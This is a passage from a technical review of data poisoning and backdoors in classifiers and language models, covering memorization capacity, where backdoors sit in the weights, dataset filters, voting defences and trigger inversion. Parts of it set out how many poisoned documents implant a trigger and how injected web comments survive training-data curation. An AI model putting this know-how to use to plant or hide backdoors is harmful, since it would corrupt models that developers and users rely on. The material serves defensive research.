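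No experiment has come close to using the number of poisoned examples that the expression gives. With a VC dimension of roughly 600 million and a target success rate of 95%, that number is about 12 billion, leaving out the unspecified constant. For 13 billion parameters, it is 260 billion.

The bound must hold for every model that fits the data, including the one that responds least to the trigger, but training favours particular solutions. In the linear example, raising the number of weak features from 10,000 to a million increased the VC dimension about a hundredfold, yet five poisoned examples were still enough. The minimum-norm solution puts weight on the shared trigger because fitting the poisoned examples that way adds the least norm, and adding weak features barely changes this.

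The experiments don't confirm the theorem. It proves that the amount of clean data is irrelevant once the attacker has billions of examples, and 250 documents are far below that range. The results of Souly and colleagues would count directly against a proof that a successful attack needs at least a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, but Manoj and Blum proved no such lower bound. Their theorem also concerns two-class classifiers that fit every training example, clean and poisoned, and a language model that reads most of its data only once may not fit every example.

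## Whether language models fit their data closely enough for spikes

The theorems on interpolation assume that a model fits every training example, but large language models are far from doing so. They read most of their text about once and finish training with a loss well above zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a lowest loss on recent text of 0.334 nats per byte (about 0.48 bits), reached by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The paper estimates by extrapolation that no model could get below 0.317 nats per byte, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. To interpolate its training text, a model would have to memorize the unpredictable part as well.

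A language model that did fit all its training data might perform worse on new text as a result. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a model trained for 100 passes over a small data set. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and rose throughout the remaining 84.

However, spikes require less than full interpolation. In the sum f̂₀ + Δ, the smooth part f̂₀ can treat most text as being as unpredictable as it really is, as long as the spiky part Δ fits particular passages. Language models fit some passages almost exactly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered entire books nearly word for word from a commercial model, with a recall score of 95.8% in one case. But well-known books probably occur many times in web data, while a poisoned document may occur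 only once.

### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by compression. A model has memorized a passage to the extent that the passage can be encoded in fewer bits using the model than using general knowledge of the language. Random tokens have no general patterns to learn, so every bit saved counts as memorization.

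Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens. The amount the models stored grew with the size of the data set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. They call their figures lower bounds, because training may not find the best solution.

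Other estimates are lower. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 for random labels. Some fine-tuning uses a small set of added weights, for which *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter in one model.

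Training time explains part of the spread. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study of invented biographies in which capacity doubled from 1 to 2 bits per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times instead of 100. In their own experiments, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact, the width a transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They conclude that earlier work underestimates capacity. But their parameter count leaves out the table of word vectors, which grew with the number of facts, so the result doesn't mean that a fixed number of parameters can hold exponentially more facts.

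### Room for 250 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens in total. Much of this text was gibberish, drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so specifying each gibberish token takes just under 18 bits. If every token were that unpredictable, storing them all would take at most 420,000 × 18, or about 7.6 million bits. The true figure is lower because each document could also contain ordinary text.

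At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model can store about 47 billion bits, and the poison would fill at most 0.016% of that. The table repeats the comparison for the other estimates, all of which come from much smaller models.

| Source of estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 13-billion-parameter model, as a multiple of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5–1 | 860–1,700 |
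| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 1,300 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 3,400 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 6,200 |

Even the smallest model in the poisoning experiments, with 600 million parameters, could store the poisoned data about 40 times over at the lowest estimate, so a lack of capacity can't explain why 100 poisoned documents failed.

The clean text, however, is 260 billion tokens, or about a trillion bytes at four bytes per token. If 0.317 nats of each byte are unpredictable, the model would need about 475 billion bits to fit all of it, ten times its capacity. Modern language models have too few parameters to store all their training tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that they have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, but a document often has thousands of tokens.

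Morris and colleagues also studied what happens when real text exceeds a model's capacity. The loss on new text rose as the data set approached that capacity, then fell quickly once the data set exceeded it. One explanation is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, which helps it generalise.

Individual passages then become hard to recover. When trained on very small sets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but when trained on large sets without duplicates, they completed training passages about as often as unseen ones. The researchers' formula also predicts that, at 100 or more training tokens per parameter, you can no longer tell from the loss on an average passage whether it was in the training data. These results describe average passages, so they may not apply to 250 documents full of gibberish,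 which are atypical.

The gibberish can also help distinguish storage from a general rule. A model that has learned only to produce random tokens after the trigger can't predict which tokens come next, so its loss should be equally high on the original poisoned documents and on new gibberish. If it has also formed spikes, its loss should be lower on the originals. The rise in perplexity on new prompts shows that the model has learned the rule, but not whether it has also formed spikes.

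### What one reading leaves behind

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions into the training data between 1 and 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a question just once raised accuracy on such questions in three benchmarks.

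This looks a lot like a spike. The insertions did not reduce the models' general abilities, and accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve. For WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, the researchers also tested the partners of the inserted sentences. The models did worse on these than on unrelated new sentences. Fitting one sentence had also affected the models' answers on its partner, as expected from a spike with some width.

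Counts of word-for-word recall can miss memorization. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorization was detectable in the loss after 4 copies, but in exact recall only after 16.

Exact recall can also overstate how much a model has memorized. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a model seemed to have memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model. The new model still completed more than 60% of them word for word. Many such completions involve standard texts such as software licences. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) could not confirm 10 to 20% of the sequences it sampled from an existing list of memorized text. *Position* (2025), a privacy paper, argues that exact recall of pretraining text usually requires repetition and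 that people overrate it as a threat.

Experiments with random data show that repetition isn't always necessary for memorization. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences, some much more common than others. To be memorized, a sequence ten times rarer than another needed only about a fifth as many presentations in 12-layer models, and about a seventh in one-layer models. Rare sequences appeared later in training on average, so the models seem to have become better at memorizing as training went on.

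To check this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences after one presentation. A language model late in pretraining might therefore form a spike from one document, although these small models had been trained only to memorize, and they forgot the old sequences as they learned the new ones.

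Wei and colleagues found similar forgetting in language models. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized them. Models also memorized a text less strongly when the same number of copies was spread over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. How well a model memorizes a passage therefore depends on the passage's share of the data, whereas the success of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents.

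This difference is evidence against treating those backdoors as a set of memorized passages. It may arise because clean text contains names, dates and phrases like those in an inserted biography, so further training keeps changing the weights that store the biography. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so further training may change the weights that store the backdoor much less. This explanation would fit the unused-directions account, but neither study tested it.

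### Memorized passages in the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate much of a model's memorized content from its general abilities. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorized passage has high curvature in some direction, but that direction differs between passages, so it looks flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts share remain curved. The flat directions resemble the private directions in which the minimum-norm interpolator stores its wrong labels.

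The researchers removed the flattest components from three layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Exact recall of memorized passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also hurt the model's general performance somewhat.

They applied the same method to an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
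|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images given the wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled training images given the true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

This edit is close to removing Δ and leaving f̂₀. The gain in accuracy on new images shows that memorizing the wrong labels had reduced it, as in tempered overfitting. A classifier trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

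The language model results show that a flat direction can hold a rare fact or perhaps a precise calculation, as well as a passage. After the edit, the model's arithmetic scores fell to 66–74% of their original level, and its scores on factual questions without a source text fell to 74–86%. Recall fell most for rarely mentioned facts. Logical reasoning hardly changed.

Merullo and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their method might not distinguish a spike from a second rule. A direction that affects only the response to the trigger would look flat when measured on ordinary text, whether the model had stored each poisoned document separately or learned one rule from all of them. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains benign overfitting as noise confined to directions that don't affect predictions on test inputs. That description would also fit a backdoor in a direction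 that ordinary inputs don't use.

Memorized content is not stored separately, either. When Nguyen and colleagues restored a one-layer model's feedforward layers from before the change of data, the model again recalled some of the old sequences, even with its new attention weights. The feedforward layers had stored the sequences but depended on attention to identify them. In larger language models, according to a review of earlier experiments in *Position* (2026), verbatim recall relies on general language abilities and cannot be attributed to specific weights alone.

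### Where backdoors sit

Most detailed work on backdoors inside language models concerns the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models. To locate them, researchers copy one component's activity from a run with the real trigger into a run without it, then measure how far the output shifts towards the planted language.

Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms in the first 7.5 to 25% of the layers, before it reaches the attention heads that the backdoor shares with ordinary text. Switching off these shared heads made German text harder to predict, with or without the trigger. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. They suggest that French acts as a default in these models because so much of their training data is French. The overlap therefore identifies heads that take part in the backdoor, but the backdoor may not need them.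 The researchers leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing circuits in the same way.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that several early attention heads combine the French trigger's three words, none contributing more than about 3% of the effect, and that the last feedforward layer contributes about 63%. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders and 70% of the time in the sixth, so its effect is broader than a spike around one exact string would be.

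Disrupting the signal in the middle layers, where it seems to follow a separate direction, stops the switch. It is less certain that this direction is at right angles to the ordinary one for French, because the ordinary direction has no stable form in many of those layers. The study also covers only one trigger in one model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the internal activity of two Gaperon models into many features. Some detected the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, which shows that a component can respond to a trigger without causing the behaviour. Switching off other features, in the stream of information that runs between layers, did stop the change, and activating some of them changed the language without any trigger. This is good evidence for a direction that carries the backdoor.

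Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor for German or for upper- or lower-case text also disabled the one for French. These backdoors probably share a mechanism that controls the form of the output. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly kept working after the others were removed. The model may have to store each such sentence separately, like a memorized passage, but the trigger still produced the sentence after texts that were not in the training data.

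Bouger and colleagues summarise earlier studies that located backdoors in different parts of the model. One found them in early feedforward layers, another found them in deeper layers, and a third disabled them by removing about 3% of the attention heads. The studies used different models and triggers, so backdoors may have no common location.

Experiments of this kind average over many prompts that share a trigger, which brings out what the prompts have in common and cancels whatever is specific to a single document. If a language model fit its data with both a shared rule and spikes specific to single documents, as the linear model did, these experiments would detect the rule and miss the spikes.

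## Removing poison before and during training

A developer who suspects a training set is poisoned can dilute the poison with clean data, keep the model from fitting it, or try to find and delete it. The three accounts make different predictions about which will work.

### Adding clean data

Diluting the poison with clean data cannot remove a spike or a rule that lies along a direction in which the clean data do not vary. Dilution should help only if the clean data vary along the trigger's direction, or if the planted behaviour has no trigger and clean examples contradict it directly.

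In most experiments, diluting poisoned data with clean data does little to stop a model from learning a trigger. Souly and colleagues enlarged a fine-tuning set a hundredfold and needed hardly any more poisoned examples to implant one, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data even strengthened the trigger. Dilution does seem to work against a general disposition. Draganov and colleagues used poisoned data to make Gemma-3, an open model from Google, favor Catholicism. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. A fixed number of poisoned examples should therefore have less effect as a developer adds clean data.

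Removing most of the poison can still leave much of its effect. Graf and colleagues varied the amount of poison in a fixed amount of pretraining text. In their largest model, cutting the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.001% lowered the shift towards the attacker's preferred company only from 19.0 to 11.2 percentage points. In the smallest model, the shift fell from 18.6 to 3.0 points.

Clean data worked better at the end of training. At the 0.1% rate, the shift in the largest model dropped from 19.0 to 2.6 points after it was fine-tuned on clean instructions.

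### Penalties and early stopping

The example with 100 training points shows why a penalty on large weights affects isolated errors and triggers differently. If the developer adds a ridge penalty λ to the minimum-norm interpolator, the model fits only a share 1/(1 + λ) of the part of each label that its general rules don't explain, so every spike shrinks by roughly that factor.

The table compares two versions of the training set. In one, five points of class +1 have isolated wrong labels. In the other, five poisoned examples from class −1 share a trigger and the label +1.

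| Penalty λ | Output at a point wrongly labelled −1 | Score of a new triggered input from class −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | +0.67 |
| 1 | −0.06 | +0.44 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| 5 | +0.54 | −0.03 |

A positive number in the middle column means the model doesn't fit the wrong label, and one in the last column means the backdoor works. With a penalty of 2, the model no longer has spikes, but the backdoor still works. Removing the backdoor takes a penalty of about 4.6, or about 12 if ten poisoned examples share the trigger.

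Such a penalty barely hurts performance here because nearly all of the 100 points support the clean rule. But real data contain useful features that occur in only a few examples, and a penalty strong enough to remove a rare trigger would remove those too.

Early stopping has a similar effect. In the same example, a model trained by gradient descent without a penalty learns the clean rule almost at once and the backdoor somewhat later. Fitting the isolated wrong labels takes it about four times as long as starting to misclassify new triggered inputs. A developer who stops training between those two points gets a model that has the backdoor but not the spikes.

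With heavy poisoning, there may be no useful point at which to stop training, because the network can fit the poison long before it learns the clean task, as it did in experiments by Li and colleagues.

Rare poison leaves more time to stop training before the model learns it. In the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, stopping about halfway would have avoided the backdoor, but the model would have missed half of its training and been trained on only half of the poison.

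### Filtering by loss

Models usually fit isolated wrong labels late and common triggers early. A filter that deletes high-loss examples therefore misses common triggers. Deleting low-loss examples instead misses isolated wrong labels and also removes the easiest clean data.

Developers can choose defences that assume poisoned examples have higher loss than clean ones, or defences that assume they have lower loss. Manoj and Blum describe Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization, a defence of the first kind, which repeatedly selects the examples with the lowest loss and trains on those. They report that it has worked against backdoors in practice. Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method of Li and colleagues, treats the lowest-loss examples as suspicious. Either assumption can be right, depending on how common and how strong the trigger is.

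Because the losses of clean and poisoned images overlap, Anti-Backdoor Learning first widens the gap between them. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, training raises an example's loss whenever it falls below 0.5. This keeps the losses of clean examples near 0.5, but the losses of many poisoned examples fall too fast to be kept there.

The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. During the remaining 80 epochs, it trains normally on the other 99% and deliberately raises the loss on the 1%.

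On CIFAR-10, this defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. On a training set without poison, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

The method set aside 500 images, so at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned ones stayed in the training data with the attacker's label. If the model had fitted each poisoned image with a separate spike, unlearning 500 of them would not have affected the rest. The defence can work only because the poisoned images share a rule, so its success is some of the better evidence against spikes in image backdoors.

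Deleting poison is much less effective after the model has learned it. For one attack, Li and colleagues removed the most suspicious 20% of the images and fine-tuned all layers of the backdoored network on the rest. The attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time. Retraining from scratch on the same images reduced the success rate to 11.2%.

The defence was weaker against triggers that blend into the whole image. One such attack still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time across three data sets. Li and colleagues suspect that these triggers resemble patterns in clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with hats and tennis balls. Later methods refine the split between clean and suspicious data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists one that keeps adjusting the two pools and another that gradually reduces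 the number of clean examples in the suspicious pool.

None of this carries over easily to pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter run, 1% of the data is 2.6 billion tokens. Even if that 1% included all the poison, it would contain about 6,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one, so raising the loss on it would mostly damage the model's ordinary knowledge.

Much of that poison was also random text. Its loss stays high even after the model has learned the trigger, so a filter that removes low-loss examples would miss it.

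### Outlier filters

Other filters look for examples whose internal features differ from those of the rest of their class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the examples furthest out along it. The method assumes that the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are far apart compared with the variation within each group. In the paper's experiments, the separation was large enough in the features of a trained network, but not in the raw images.

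How far apart the groups must be depends on the poison rate. If a share ε of a class is poisoned and the two averages differ by Δ along some direction, the poison adds

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance in that direction. The filter can find the direction only if this makes it stand out. Suppose that clean data vary little along it and have a standard deviation of at most 1 in any other direction. Then Δ has to exceed about 3.3 at a poison rate of 10%, 10 at 1% and 32 at 0.1%.

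A shared trigger can produce such a gap, whether the model learns it as an easy feature or as a rule in an unused direction. Spikes cannot produce one because each poisoned example has its own direction, so the group has no common shift.

An attacker can also keep the gap small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled poison that was hard to tell from the target class. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the filter flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, it found no poison, even though it was given the class to search. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones, so the poison must have looked more typical of its class than many clean images.

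Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared filters on many attacks in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures caught all the poison from the BadNets patch attack but only 1.1% from an attack designed to hide the separation between poisoned and clean images. The method also flagged 4% to 48% of the clean images, depending on the attack.

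Their own method, confusion training, makes the model forget the clean task. After ordinary training on the suspicious data, the model continues training on that data together with a small set of trusted clean images, which get new random wrong labels at every step. These heavily weighted labels break the link between natural features and classes. The link between trigger and label remains because the trusted images contain no trigger. Any training example whose label the model can still predict is then suspect.

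This method caught at least 96% of the poison in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, while flagging at most 3.5% of the clean images on average. The developer needs only 250 to 2,000 trusted images, which don't have to be labelled. The method depends on a pattern that many poisoned examples share, so it will probably miss a single mislabelled target.

### What adversarial training can reveal

Manoj and Blum proved that, under strong assumptions, a developer can defeat backdoors without inspecting individual examples. The developer must know the set of possible triggers, and no trigger may change an input's true label. Adversarial training then minimises the robust loss, which is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong when each is altered by the most harmful trigger in the set.

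Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a spam message and labels it "not spam". A robust model has to classify the message as spam, which counts as a training error. A model that learns the attacker's label will misclassify ordinary spam when the trigger is added, which also counts as an error. With enough poison, no model can achieve a low robust loss, and the developer can reject the data. If the robust loss is low, the model is also robust to all the permitted triggers on most new inputs.

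The theorem also requires enough clean data, a robust loss of limited complexity (finite VC dimension) and a way to minimise that loss, which can be computationally infeasible. Manoj and Blum tested an approximate version on handwritten digits, with triggers that could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

| Poison rate | Robust training loss | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
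|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 24% | 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 27% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 41% | 100% | 5% |

The robust loss rises by about the poison rate. Manoj and Blum could measure this loss only to within about two percentage points, so the rise from 0.1% poison would be too small to detect. At 5% poison, though, adversarial training had already stopped the backdoor, with clean accuracy about two points lower than under ordinary training.

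Ordinary label noise also raises the robust loss, so a high value doesn't prove an attack. A language model's trigger could be almost any phrase, so the model's developer would find it hard to list the possibilities.

Manoj and Blum also proved that a solution to either of two tasks yields a solution to the other. The first task is filtering, which means deleting enough poison that adversarial training on the remaining data gives a robust model. The second is robust learning, which means producing a robust model from the poisoned data by any method.

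Robust learning follows easily from filtering. If the filter keeps nearly all of the clean data and some model has low robust loss on the remaining data, adversarial training will find a model that does. The proof holds when up to a third of the data is poisoned.

Conversely, a robust model's predictions differ from the attacker's labels, so its errors indicate which examples to remove. This proof holds when at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and the learning method tolerates twice the actual poison rate.

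The equivalence concerns how much data the two tasks need. It extends to computing time only where the developer can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with some linear classifiers. Under these assumptions, a training method cannot avoid the problem of identifying poison, even if it never deletes an example.

### Guarantees from splitting the data

Other defences provide guarantees that hold however the model learns the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

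If the winning class c has n_c votes, no attacker can change the result by adding or removing up to

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

examples. The maximum is over all other classes c′, and the term 1[c′ < c] adds one vote if c′ would win a tie, because ties go to the class with the lower number.

Suppose that 50 models vote on a picture, with 34 votes for "truck", 10 for "automobile" and 6 spread over other classes. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "truck" to "automobile", which narrows the gap by two. Twelve such moves produce a tie at 22 votes each. "Automobile" has the lower class number in CIFAR-10 and would win, so the guarantee is

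ρ = ⌊(34 − 11) / 2⌋ = 11.

An attacker cannot change the answer by adding eleven examples, whatever those examples are. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only five altered examples.

The developer sees only the votes of models that may already contain poison, but the guarantee still applies because it works in both directions. The ensemble would have given the same answer if up to 11 of the examples had been left out of training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this also protects inputs containing a trigger, provided the trigger doesn't already cause models trained without poison to misclassify them.

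The price is accuracy, since each model sees only a small part of the data.

| Data set | Parts | Examples per part | Clean accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |

If the attacker can change only labels, the models can learn general features from all the images without using any labels. On CIFAR-10, this let Levine and Feizi split the training data into 1,000 parts and guarantee the prediction for the median image against 392 wrong labels, with 89.0% accuracy. The usual guarantee assumes that changing one example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on that part. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information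 from inside the models to work out how much damage wrong labels can do.

Extra clean data lets voting over parts withstand more poison. If each model needs 1,000 examples, a hundred times as much data allows a hundred times as many parts, and the number of poisoned examples the vote is guaranteed to withstand grows with the number of parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting over parts comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as each model learns from as few examples as possible.

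Splitting the data this way is impractical for pretraining. It can guarantee protection against at most half as many poisoned documents as there are parts, so protecting against 250 documents takes at least 500 parts. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens per model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

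Fine-tuning needs much less data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 tool-use examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool call. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

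Running all 500 copies in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model has a backdoor, all 500 copies start with it.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested voting against attacks far larger than any guarantee would cover. They poisoned 10% of a preference dataset so that the model would insert a chosen name into its answers. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on an ensemble of 20. Each ensemble model's share of the data was presumably still about 10% poisoned, but held only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. The drop fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, though voting also helps if the models make mistakes on different prompts.

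### Filters for language-model data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried to filter poison from fine-tuning data with three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found none of the poison, which looked like ordinary, relevant training text.

*GradSentry* (2026) had more success by computing each example's gradient, which shows how the example would change the model, and measuring how evenly it spreads over different directions. Poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones, and the filter worked across several attacks and poison rates. It has not been tested on pretraining, where computing a separate gradient for every document would take a lot of compute. Draganov and colleagues report that some poison survived every data-level filter they tried on it.

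Filtering pretraining data takes little computing power if the developer knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed a check against a list of suspicious terms, and a classifier checked the rest, which took an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't write such a list.

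General quality filters can still catch crude poison. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier on their own poisoned documents, which they had not tried to disguise, and it rated all of them low quality.

Graf and colleagues measured how much injected text would survive ordinary curation. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, simulated injection by replacing reader comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the open pipeline used to build the Dolma 3 training set.

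| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

A comment on a page has about a 1 in 25 chance of reaching the training set. The filters don't specifically detect the poison. Pages with their original comments passed the last three stages 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with injected comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

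If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, even an imperfect filter can stop it. Removing 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that Souly and colleagues found too few to create one. But the attacker can offset this filter by planting ten times as many.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try to poison between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 through curation, which they consider feasible with automated tools. But 250 pages may be too few for a working backdoor. The comments they injected averaged only 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. In the agent experiments, 2,500 short documents had almost no effect, although the planted behaviour there was more complex.

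Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to shift a model's opinions. They suggest that developers remove reader comments or filter them separately, because current pipelines filter whole pages and can let through a poisoned comment if the article is good.

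## Finding a backdoor in a trained model

People who download a finished model usually get no training data to filter. They can test the model on ordinary inputs, but these almost never contain the trigger, so the score looks the same with or without a backdoor. They can also study the weights and try inputs that no ordinary user would send. What they can find this way depends on how the model stored the poisoned data.

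### What a search can look for

If a trigger works on many inputs, the same change makes the model give the attacker's answer on all of them, so a search can test each candidate change on many inputs at once. A narrow spike in the fitted function changes the answer only near one training point, so this search has no shared change to find.

In the linear example with 100 training points, how the size of a change is measured also matters. In a linear model, a given change shifts every input's score by the same amount, so there is always a single change that works across inputs. The table shows the smallest such change, by two measures, that brings a typical input of class −1 to the class boundary.

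| Training data | Length of the change | Sum of absolute changes to the features |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five isolated wrong labels | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Five poisoned examples with a shared trigger | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Judged by the length of the change needed to trigger them, the isolated wrong labels look more suspicious than the backdoor. But that short change alters thousands of weak features by tiny amounts, and it is no more compact than changing the strong feature. The backdoor's trigger is a single feature with a large weight, so it stands out when changes are judged by compactness. A search for compact changes would find the backdoor here and miss the isolated wrong labels.

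### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion reconstructs a backdoor's trigger from the trained model. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed an early version for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but not the poisoned data.

The method first assumes that some class t is the attacker's target. It then looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how far the pattern replaces the image:

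x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Gradient descent adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · Σ m

over many clean images x. The first term rewards patterns that make the model answer t, and the second rewards small ones. The method adjusts λ so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

After repeating this for every class, the method compares the sizes of the resulting patterns. A class with a much smaller pattern than the others is suspect. A pattern's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Suppose the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance is 15. A pattern of 30 pixels then has an index of 70/(1.4826 × 15), or 3.1. The method flags small patterns with an index above 2.

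In a test, six backdoored classifiers all had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the method found a pattern of about 12 pixels in the same corner as the attacker's 16-pixel square. For two face-recognition models with a different type of backdoor, the pattern it found was in a different place from the trigger and less than a sixth of its size, but worked just as well.

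Narrow spikes don't easily explain how one small pattern can work on nearly all images. An unused direction or an easy feature could explain it, since either would respond to the trigger whatever else is in the image. But the researchers used poison rates of 10% to 20% in the four models they poisoned themselves, so the test doesn't show how well inversion works on rare poison.

Inversion can also find patterns that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) shows that a pattern reconstructed for an unpoisoned class worked almost perfectly. In CIFAR-10, the pattern for "airplane" resembled an airplane. A strong natural feature worked like a trigger, as with Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis balls.

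The search can also miss a real backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods limited to fixed patterns miss triggers such as a change in an image's style.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words cannot change gradually as pixels can. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared its own method with older ones on small language models, and its own did best. Several of the older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but did much worse on a three-token phrase.

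Finding and disabling one trigger may not remove the backdoor. According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, other patterns could still activate image backdoors more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance level.

### A pocket around one image

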